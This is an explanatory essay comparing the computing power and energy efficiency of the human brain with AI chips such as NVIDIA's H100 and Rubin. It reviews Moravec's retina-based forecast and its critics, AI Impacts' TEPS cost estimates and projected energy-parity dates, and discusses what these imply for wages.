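# The efficiency of computing hardware compared with the human brain, and its economic consequences

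## Brains, chips and what it means for them to be equal

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. For decades researchers have asked how much computing hardware it would take to do the same work, how much power that hardware would draw and what it would cost. Economists use the answers to reason about wages in a world where machines can do most jobs. Published answers differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Some of that spread reflects ignorance about the brain, but much of it comes from people using the same words for different quantities.

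### The brain as a physical device

An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kg. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a range from 1,017 to 2,021 grams. The brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and a similar number of other cells. Neurons meet at junctions called synapses, typically 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down its output fibre. At each synapse, the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next cell's voltage. The size of this effect, called the synaptic weight, changes with experience, and much of learning consists of these changes.

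The figure of 20 watts is calculated from the glucose the brain uses. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, uses a median of 77 milligrams a minute for young adults. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules, so the brain uses about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 joules a second, which is 20 watts. The whole body at rest uses roughly 100 watts, so the brain, at 2% of the body's weight, accounts for a fifth of its resting energy use (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025, *The metabolic costs of cognition*).

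Some published figures are lower. Zimmer (2006), in *You’re a Dim Bulb*, repeated an engineer's figure of 10 watts, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 12. Figures for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, are easily mistaken for figures for the whole brain. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* puts the cortex alone at 249 kilocalories a day, or 12 watts. A factor of two hardly matters in comparisons that span several orders of magnitude, but a factor of a hundred would. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, give a figure that low, but it covers only what they define as computation in the cortex. They estimate that long-distance communication, which the brain also needs, uses more than twenty times as much energy.

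How often neurons fire is harder to measure, because electrodes tend to pick up the more active ones. Lennie instead estimated the rate from the cortex's energy use. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, and restoring a neuron's ion balance after one spike takes about 2.2 billion of these molecules. The cortex makes roughly 3.4 × 10^21 of them a minute. Half are used to pump ions, and most of that pumping keeps resting cells charged, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 a minute for spikes. Divided among 19 billion cortical neurons, this is enough for 0.16 spikes per second each. Even with every doubtful input set to lower the energy needed per spike, Lennie's estimate reached only 0.94. Many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed 100 spikes per second, a rate that would multiply the cortex's energy use by about eighty. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, so the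 common figure of 1 is at the top of that range.

Jamadar and colleagues report that grey matter, the tissue that holds the synapses, uses 49% of its energy for transmission at synapses and 9% for spikes. Most of the rest goes to maintaining resting voltages and the cells' upkeep. Lennie estimates that spikes and the synaptic currents they trigger use only 13% of the energy in the human cortex. These shares come from models, whose results differ. There is more consistent evidence that a demanding mental task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%. An idle brain therefore uses nearly as much energy as a busy one, which complicates any attempt to calculate its energy use per unit of output.

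### The chip

Most AI runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips with thousands of arithmetic units that multiply and add in parallel. A small amount of fast memory sits beside those units, and most of the rest is in separate stacks next to the processor. The Rubin GPU, which NVIDIA is selling in late 2026, has 288 gigabytes of this stacked memory and can read it at 19.2 terabytes a second. In its own comparisons, NVIDIA assumes that one version of the product draws 1,800 watts per GPU.

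A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, which play roughly the role of synaptic weights. They are stored in the outer memory and must be moved to the arithmetic units every time the model produces a token (a word or piece of a word). Moving them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. For NVIDIA's older H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per arithmetic operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit read from memory. At those rates, fetching a 16-bit parameter takes 187 picojoules, roughly 180 times the energy of the multiplication and addition that use it, which together take about 1 picojoule.

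The ratio varies between sources, depending on the type of memory and the arithmetic operation being compared. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for a recent kind of memory, which would lower the ratio to about 50. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* quotes a ratio of about 64,000 between the energy needed to fetch two 32-bit numbers and the energy needed to add them. At all of these ratios, fetching takes more energy than arithmetic when a chip uses each fetched number once.

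Chips therefore process requests in batches, fetching each parameter once and applying it to many users' requests, which spreads the energy of the fetch across them. If loading the model takes energy k and the arithmetic for one token takes energy m, then with b requests in a batch each token takes about m + k/b. On the H100 figures above, the two terms are equal at around 180 requests. However, larger batches make each user wait longer for the next word.

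Neural tissue has no such separation, because a synapse both stores a weight and applies it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the brain therefore uses no energy to move data. That goes too far if Levy and Calvert are right about how much energy the brain uses to send signals over distance. But the brain does avoid fetching its weights, so it can serve a single "user" efficiently. It also holds more weights than a GPU. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, multiplies the number of synapses by an estimated 4.7 bits each and gets 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times the memory of one Rubin GPU.

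### Operations per second, and what kind of operation

The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is written like scientific notation, with some significant digits and an exponent. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. "Compute" means capacity measured in FLOP/s.

The definition leaves out how long the numbers are. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, while a 64-bit number carries about sixteen decimal digits. The work of multiplying two numbers grows much faster than their length, both by hand and in circuits, so one chip has several speeds, depending on the length of the numbers. The table compares the speeds NVIDIA lists for one Rubin GPU with 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith, reasoning largely from synapses and spikes, thinks is more likely than not to be enough to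 do what a brain does.

| Length of number | FLOP/s of one Rubin GPU | Multiple of 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^16 | 35 |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 17.5 |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 4 |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 | 0.13 |
| 64-bit | 3.3 × 10^13 | 0.03 |

The same chip equals thirty-five brains or a thirtieth of one, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. There is no fixed conversion between precisions, because programmers can assemble a 64-bit result from several low-precision operations. NVIDIA rates the chip at 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 64-bit matrix arithmetic done this way, six times its native speed. In *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery*, the numerical analysts Agullo, Anzt and colleagues (2026) hope their field will stop quoting FLOP/s alone and count the information a machine processes in a given time and with a given energy.

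Short number formats seem to be the fair basis for comparing computers with brains. Carlsmith cites estimates of 6 to 7 bits for the precision of a neuron's voltage and at least 4.7 bits for the strength of a synapse, and guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough. A comparison that uses 64-bit speeds, as is customary for scientific supercomputers, penalizes the machine for computing with more precision than neurons have.

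### Three kinds of parity

Brain estimates, such as Carlsmith's 10^15, are estimates of how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. They do not imply that neurons perform FLOPs. Carlsmith compares the problem to studying the only bridge over a river, which is made of steel, to learn how many bricks it would take to build another. Studying the steel bridge may show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not the smallest number needed, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "is".

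A machine reaches capacity parity when it matches the brain's estimated FLOP/s, however much power it draws. It reaches energy parity when it does the same work as a brain using the same energy, and cost parity when it does a piece of work for what a person would be paid to do it.

Suppose a hypothetical machine performs 10^15 FLOP/s, draws 1,000 watts and rents for $40 an hour, electricity included. In one hour, its software can write a report that a person would also write in an hour, for $30. On Carlsmith's estimate, the machine has capacity parity with the brain. But it uses 1,000 watt-hours where the person's brain uses 20, so it misses energy parity by a factor of 50, and it misses cost parity by $10. If the rent fell to $15, the machine would cost half as much as the person while still using 50 times as much energy as the person's brain. This is possible because a kilowatt-hour of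 electricity costs a matter of cents, and the cost of hiring a person has little to do with the energy their brain uses.

Capacity parity is the weakest of these conditions. Carlsmith assumes that memory and the speed of access to it are sufficient, but on a real machine they may not be. Energy parity depends on what is counted on each side. A brain uses 20 watts, but it needs a body that uses 100. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt site, which is 2,500 watts per GPU, including everything around the chips. Comparing a bare brain with a whole data centre, or a whole person with a bare chip, biases the result.

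### Matching a brain, simulating a brain

All these definitions concern what a brain can do. Reproducing how it does so usually takes far more computation. Carlsmith reports estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom that range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of neural populations to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that tracks individual molecules. Even coarse simulations need a lot of hardware. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a simulation of billions of neurons on 1,000 GPUs that gave each neuron 100 incoming synapses, a tenth or less of the number in a real brain.

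Some of the largest power figures come from this second project. *AHaH Computing* (2014) extrapolated from an IBM simulation of a cat-sized cortex and estimated that a human-sized one running in real time would need more than 7 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. A single 1,800-watt GPU now exceeds the 10^15 estimate. Better chips explain part of the gap, but the two power figures also measure different things, and the power needed to simulate a cortex is a poor guide to the power needed to draft a contract or read an X-ray.

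Matching the brain's abilities does not require simulating it, either. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. But according to Carlsmith, as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. By then, language models were already writing passable prose without simulating any animal's nervous system.

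### Training and inference

Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters over a vast number of examples. Inference is running the finished model. Training takes far more computation. By figures that Carlsmith cites, the image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. Estimates of the brain's computation concern inference, so a machine can have capacity parity and still be useless without a trained model to run on it.

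Zador and colleagues put the energy needed to train a frontier language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for 285,000 years. This comparison understates the energy that human learning takes, because a brain needs a body to learn. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body at 100 watts, which comes to about 22 megawatt-hours over 25 years. Training the model still takes more than 2,000 times as much. Unlike an upbringing, though, a trained model can be copied, so its training energy can be spread over many users. With a billion users, it comes to 50 watt-hours each, enough to run one brain for two and a half hours. Brains also have no separate training phase, so the 20 watts an accountant's brain uses power both this year's work and the learning that improves next year's.

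### Why the comparison bears on wages

Employers care about the price of an hour's work. Someone else bears the fixed cost of training, and employers pay for it only through the price of inference. If a machine can do a mental task as well as a person, an employer has little reason to pay the person more than the machine would cost, so the price of the hardware and its electricity becomes a ceiling on the wage for that task. The ceiling therefore depends on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. At a given price per FLOP/s, it is a hundred times higher for a job that needs 10^17 FLOP/s than for one that needs 10^15. The ceiling holds only if there are enough machines to meet demand. While machines are scarce, employers bid against one another for them, and the rent of a machine can rise towards the wage of the person it would replace.

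## Moravec's estimate from the retina and its price forecast

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing capacity from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job researchers understand fairly well. He worked out how much computing a machine needs to do the retina's job, then scaled the answer up to the whole brain. This method doesn't require deciding how much arithmetic a synapse or a spike is equivalent to. He then used the price trend of computers to predict when a machine with the whole brain's capacity would cost $1,000.

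### From the retina to the brain

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of cells at the back of the eye. Its roughly 100 million neurons process the image, and about a million output fibres carry the results to the brain. Each fibre signals differences in brightness within one patch of the image, either across space (edges) or over time (motion). Moravec estimated that the retina does this for a million patches about ten times a second.

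Programs for robot vision do something similar. By Moravec's count they need about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, an instruction being a single step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

10^6 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

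The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so the whole brain comes to:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's inputs were rough, and he did not always use the same ones. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he put each detection at a few hundred instructions, which would bring the retina to 2,000 or 3,000 MIPS, but he still gave its total as "over 1,000". He also scaled by weight in that paper, using 50,000 MIPS per gram of tissue. At that rate, a retina worth 1,000 MIPS weighs 0.02 grams, and a brain of 1,500 grams needs 75 million MIPS, which he rounded to "almost 100 million". The retinal dimensions he gave in 1998, under a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, would allow a brain-to-retina size ratio as low as 30,000. These discrepancies are all within a factor of about three, which is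 tolerable in what Moravec called a "risky extrapolation".

Moravec used chess to support his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But the only basis for that fraction is the brain estimate, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

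Moravec's memory estimate has held up better. He allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, which falls within Olin-Ammentorp's later range of 59 to 590 terabytes. He also noted that computers had long had about one byte of memory for every instruction per second, and that his estimates of the brain's memory and speed had the same ratio. This is weak evidence about the brain's speed, because he attributed the ratio in computers to customers' dislike of machines that were short of either.

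### Scaling by neurons or by volume

The method of scaling from retina to brain affects the estimate far more than the imprecise inputs do. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the mid-1980s he scaled by number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second. For his 1998 work he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

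The gap is wider with the modern count of 86 billion neurons, which gives the brain 860 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons then gives just under 10^12. Counting cells instead of measuring tissue therefore changes the answer about a hundredfold, even though both methods use the same retina and vision programs.

The journal published readers' comments and Moravec's replies as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), beginning with an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the range of brain-simulation estimates that Carlsmith reports, objected there that the retina and cortex cannot be compared by volume because the retina is a flat, highly optimized sheet and the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to count neurons and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too low. However, counting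 neurons makes the brain equivalent to fewer retinas, which would lower the estimate rather than raise it.

Moravec replied that the same material and energy can make two small neurons or one twice the size, so evolution should get as much computation as possible out of each cubic centimetre. A large neuron with ten thousand synapses may do the work of fifty small ones. This is a reasonable argument against counting cells, but it does not show that every cubic centimetre of the brain computes as much as the retina does. Much of the brain's bulk consists of fibres that carry signals from one place to another, and scaling by volume counts them as if they computed as much as the retina's circuits. Moravec conceded that his estimate could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into ordinary tissue.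 He said it could also be too low, because the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent and may have evolved better designs.

Sandberg also made an estimate from the cortex. He assumed 10^14 links between columns (small groups of about 100 neurons), with each link carrying 100 spikes a second. At one instruction per spike, that makes 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. But Lennie's energy budget rules out 100 spikes a second as an average. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, Sandberg's method gives 10^13 to 10^14 instructions per second, which is within a factor of ten of Moravec's figure.

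The retina method can account for computing inside neurons, which a count of spikes would miss. Another commenter, Paul Hughes, suggested that structures inside each neuron might do a great deal of hidden computing. Moravec answered that his comparison starts from the whole retina's output, so it already includes any computing inside the cells, unless the retina "provides results no one yet suspects".

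### The thousand-dollar machine

In 1998 the largest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to have more than enough power for a human mind within a decade, but he saw no reason to use such a machine to imitate one person. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000". Computing power at a given price had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. Doubling every year gives a millionfold increase in twenty years. He therefore expected suitable computers in the 2020s and home computers with 100 million MIPS before 2030.

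It was the latest in a series of forecasts, which Moravec set out in 2004:

| Made in | Basis of the brain estimate | Operations per second | Machine expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10^12 | A few billion dollars, after ten years of effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 | $10,000, by about 2020 or 2030 |
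| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | $1,000, by about 2030 |

Between the last two rows, Moravec raised the computing requirement tenfold and cut the price tenfold, but the forecast date hardly changed because new data had shown computing costs falling faster than he had assumed.

The $1,000 threshold is odd because an employer would pay far more than that to replace a worker. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI, pointed out that a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour. Grace put the sensible threshold at around $1 million, for a machine that runs day and night for three years and replaces labour at $50 an hour. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every four years, as Grace assumed, raising the threshold a thousandfold brings the date forward by a little over a decade.

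Supercomputers developed as quickly as Moravec forecast. IBM's Roadrunner reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, using 64-bit numbers. TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest machines, now lists five systems that exceed 10^18 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure for one brain.

Whether $1,000 of hardware reaches Moravec's figure of 10^14 depends on what one counts. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999 for the card alone. Its peak speed with 32-bit numbers is about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a little over half of Moravec's figure. With 4-bit numbers NVIDIA advertises about 1.8 × 10^15, eighteen times his figure, but this assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications.

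The 4-bit figure should not be compared with MIPS, which measure instructions on much longer numbers. Moravec also took his MIPS from benchmark suites, which time ordinary programs as they fetch data, branch and wait for memory, whereas a FLOP/s rating is the speed of a chip when all its arithmetic units are busy at once. He had seen this difference in his own work in 1992, when he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the workstation on his desk. He made a similar distinction for Deep Blue, whose special chips did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS at chess, while its general-purpose part could do only 1,000 MIPS.

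On the other hand, detecting edges is largely a matter of multiplying and adding neighbouring points, which graphics chips do very well, so the 32-bit rating seems a fair stand-in. Grace used a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted to real computers, in which a machine's speed in millions of FLOP/s is about 2.3 times its MIPS raised to the power 0.89. The formula converts 100 million MIPS to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which the $999 card exceeds. For parallel arithmetic, the forecast was right to within a factor of about two after nearly three decades.

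The forecast was less accurate for general-purpose processors, the kind Moravec had in mind. Personal computers had reached 100 MIPS by 1997, and yearly doubling would have taken them to about 400,000 MIPS by 2009. Moravec's figure for a home computer in 2009, which Grace quotes, was 10,000 MIPS, and he then estimated that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Memory has lagged further. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about one six-thousandth of the 100 terabytes he thought a brain's worth of computing would need.

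### Hardware without software

Using prices collected by AI Impacts, Grace calculated in 2015 that hardware matching Moravec's estimate cost about $3 an hour to run. Grace remarked that if hardware were all that mattered, the robot revolution would already have happened. A machine with enough speed and memory still needs a program. AI Impacts later suspected that the $3 figure was too high, because other data indicated that since 2008 computing had cost less than a third of the price Grace used.

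In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a higher estimate of 10^16 calculations per second. By Grace's figures, that much computing power cost $1,000 an hour in 2015, and its price would fall to $100 an hour in about four years. That date also passed without machines that could do most human work.

Moravec wrote in 2000 that perhaps by 2010 there would be "universal robots" that people could program for almost any simple chore. They would have 5,000 MIPS, about the computing power of a lizard's brain on his scale. Home computers had twice that power by 2009, but nobody had built the robots.

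Several of the 1998 commenters had anticipated the difficulty. Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, recalled that the Fifth Generation project had emphasized how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second, but had achieved little. Duch wrote that machines needed the right structure as well as speed, and that nobody yet knew how to represent everyday knowledge in a machine.

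In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI researchers' computers had been too slow all along, whereas his former adviser, John McCarthy, had held that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec described how researchers had used $10 million computers in the 1960s, $1 million ones in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Because their budgets fell as fast as prices, their programs ran at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. When their machines became more powerful, around 1990, programs started to read text and recognize speech, and robots drove across country.

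Hanson doubted that this history proved much. Many researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they expected slow computers to hold them back. They had instead chosen fields where they thought programs were limited by how much knowledge they contained, and faster machines would not necessarily help there. Hanson also asked whose computer speed was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, one could speed up AI by dismissing nearly all researchers and giving the rest supercomputers.

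Moravec built a small model of the trade-off between the number of researchers and the computing power each has. It assumes that 1,000 researchers cost $100,000 a year each, that each has a 100-MIPS computer costing the same amount, and that the price of computing halves every year. Their machines reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. Dismissing half the researchers and doubling the computing power of the rest moves this to year 19. With only ten researchers, each using a $10 million machine, it happens in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. He wrote that computer power was the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time, and that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines.

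Hanson made clear in his last reply that this was a considerable retreat. A full model would have to specify how the number of successful experiments depends on both researchers and machines. If extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

Later events count against the view that brain-sized hardware is enough, but they are more favorable to the weaker claim about pace. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Price of Progress* that much of language models' recent progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models. The extra computing went largely into training, which Moravec had partly foreseen. He expected factories to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then to copy the results.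 The date when a brain's worth of inference costs $1,000 therefore has little to do with the date when someone can afford to produce a program worth running on that hardware. The pooling of computers that Hanson raised as a challenge has more or less happened, except that the few laboratories with the largest machines can also afford to employ thousands of researchers.

### Counting signals instead of instructions

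AI Impacts also tried comparing computers and brains by communication, which uses a large share of the resources of both. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) measures both in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The unit comes from Graph500, which ranks computers by how fast they can search a huge random network of nodes joined by links, or edges. The computer follows the edges outward from a starting node until it has reached every node it can.

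AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats neurons as nodes, synapses as edges, and a spike crossing a synapse as one traversal. It multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second to get 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The calculation leaves out communication inside neurons and assumes that neurons with many synapses fire about as often as those with few. It also treats the brain and the benchmark's graph as comparable, although a node in the benchmark has about 32 links and a neuron has thousands.

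*The cost of TEPS*, by AI Impacts, bases its price on Sequoia, an American supercomputer that then led the ranking with 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS. Spreading Sequoia's $250 million purchase price over five years and adding electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour gives a total of about $6,100 an hour. That is 26 cents an hour for each billion TEPS, or $4,700 to $170,000 an hour for the equivalent of a brain. The benchmark was too new to have a price trend, so AI Impacts used the trend for FLOP/s, a tenfold improvement every four years. On that basis, TEPS equivalent to a brain's would cost $100 an hour in 7 to 14 years, between 2022 and 2029.

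Raw performance has since reached the brain's range. In November 2025 NVIDIA announced a record of 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS, set with 8,192 H100 chips in a Dallas data centre. This was twice as fast as Japan's Fugaku, which had headed the Graph500 list in June, and 17 times as fast as Sequoia.

The price has fallen much more slowly than AI Impacts expected. If each H100 rents for $2 an hour, which is on the low side for 2025, the record machine costs about $16,000 an hour, and matching the brain's TEPS costs between $700 and $26,000 an hour. That is six or seven times cheaper than in 2015, whereas the forecast implied a fall of several hundredfold. The chips would have to rent for 28 cents an hour each for this machine to provide even the lowest estimate of the brain's TEPS at $100 an hour.

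The result is very different for small networks. The most efficient machine in Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by performance per watt, is a single computer in Changsha that reaches 1.8 × 10^12 TEPS on 83 watts. Ten of them would match the low end of the brain range on 830 watts, or a few cents of electricity an hour. But each searches a network of only 67 million nodes, less than a thousandth of the brain's number of neurons, and the ten would search separate networks rather than one large one. AI Impacts had expected the number of edges followed per second to matter much more than the shape of the network. The gap between these two machines suggests that size matters a great deal, so the cost of matching the brain's TEPS depends on how much of the brain's communication is local.

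Meanwhile, AI has developed in a way that makes much less use of this ability. NVIDIA's announcement contrasts the irregular networks of the benchmark with language models, whose calculations are dense and orderly. A chip running such a model multiplies long, regular blocks of numbers and seldom has to follow links to scattered locations in memory. TEPS may still be a good guide to the hardware needed to simulate a brain spike by spike, and AI Impacts offered the figure partly as a lower bound for that task. TEPS is a much weaker guide to the cost of a machine that does a person's work by other means.

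## An AI chip against a brain, per joule and per kilogram

Moravec and AI Impacts divided a machine's speed by its price. Dividing speed by power instead gives FLOP per joule (the same as FLOP/s per watt), and a chip reaches energy parity when it matches the brain on this measure. The comparison uses a chip's peak speed and power, which are well known, and 20 watts for the brain. It also needs an estimate of the brain's speed in FLOP/s. That speed is uncertain, and the brain's calculated FLOP per joule is proportional to the estimate used.

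The usual reference chip is NVIDIA's H100, whose design dates from 2022. The specifications on the University of Tübingen's *H100* page list 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, but that speed depends on "sparsity": at least two of every four numbers must be zero, so that the chip can skip them. The ordinary, or dense, figure is half as high, about 10^15 FLOP/s. The chip draws 700 watts, which gives:

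10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 700 watts = 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule

By Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, 35 times as many as the H100. The two would be equally energy-efficient if the brain's computation were equivalent to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU reaches 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 1,800 watts that is 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The table compares both chips with six estimates for the brain, using dense speeds throughout, and shows whether the chip or the brain performs more FLOP per joule and by what factor.

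| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | H100, 8-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | chip, 3 | chip, 4 | chip, 6 | chip, 19 |
| 10^14 | brain, 3.5 | brain, 2.3 | brain, 1.8 | chip, 1.9 |
| 10^15 | brain, 35 | brain, 23 | brain, 18 | brain, 5 |
| 10^16 | brain, 350 | brain, 225 | brain, 180 | brain, 50 |
| 10^17 | brain, 3,500 | brain, 2,250 | brain, 1,800 | brain, 510 |
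| 10^18 | brain, 35,000 | brain, 22,500 | brain, 18,000 | brain, 5,100 |

The 8-bit columns are arguably the fairest, since Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit operations would be enough. The Rubin does better at 4 bits, where the brain's lead at the 10^15 estimate shrinks to a factor of 2.6. At estimates of 10^17 or more, the brain is far ahead in every column.

### Counting the rest of the data centre

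A GPU also needs ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs delivers 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The complete site is therefore slightly more efficient than an H100 alone. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it is 31 times as efficient as the site.

That may overstate the site's efficiency. At 1,800 watts each, the GPUs would take 72% of its power. *AI energy use*, a collection of analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the GPUs' share in AI data centres at about 40%. Cooling explains only part of the other 60%. For its previous generation of chips, Blackwell, NVIDIA gives a total power draw of about 1.25 times what the computing equipment uses. If the 40% share applied to Rubin, each GPU would account for 4,500 watts and the brain would lead by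 a factor of 56. Counting the whole body's 100 watts, rather than the brain's power alone, cuts the lead to a factor of 6 on NVIDIA's figures and 11 on Epoch AI's.

Chips also rarely reach their peak speeds. To allow for this and for cooling, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) assumes that AI hardware in 2026 delivers 10^12 FLOP per joule, a little under half the Rubin's 16-bit peak. On that assumption, a brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second is 50 times as energy-efficient as the hardware.

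### The trend and the date of energy parity

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the FLOP per joule of leading chips has doubled every two years. Other measurements mostly agree. Liang's *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) finds a hundredfold gain at 16-bit precision between 2012 and 2025, or about 42% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the energy efficiency of the most powerful AI systems, including data-centre overheads, rose 34% a year from 2019 to 2025.

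The fastest rate of efficiency growth comes from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years and their power consumption doubled about every 15 years, which implies that efficiency grew by about 55% a year.

At 40% a year, a tenfold improvement takes almost seven years. The next table extends the trends from the Rubin in late 2026. The whole-site column uses the slower rate of 34% because that rate also includes overheads.

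| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Rubin chip, 16-bit | Whole Rubin site, 16-bit | Rubin chip, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | already passed | already passed | already passed |
| 10^14 | 2029 | 2031 | already passed |
| 10^15 | 2036 | 2039 | 2032 |
| 10^16 | 2043 | 2047 | 2039 |
| 10^17 | 2050 | 2054 | 2045 |
| 10^18 | 2057 | 2062 | 2052 |

The dates near the bottom deserve little trust. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses a ceiling of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per joule at 16-bit precision for the present type of chip. A brain that does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP per second would have about 17 times that efficiency.

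There is also reason to doubt the nearer dates, because the Rubin is only 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 at 16-bit precision, after four years in which the trend would have produced almost a fourfold gain. Epoch AI put Meta's MTIA chip at 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in 2024, nearly the Rubin's figure. Sharma notes that the Rubin is not clearly more efficient per chip than Blackwell, because power rose from about 1 kilowatt to between 1.8 and 2.3. If 16-bit efficiency kept growing at the 12% a year seen between the H100 and the Rubin, a brain performing the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second would remain more efficient than AI chips until about 2054.

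NVIDIA has focused on arithmetic with shorter numbers. From the H100 to the Rubin, efficiency at 8-bit floating-point arithmetic rose 3.4 times, or 36% a year, which is close to the trend. But on 8-bit integers, NVIDIA rates the Rubin at 250 trillion operations a second, an eighth of the H100's speed.

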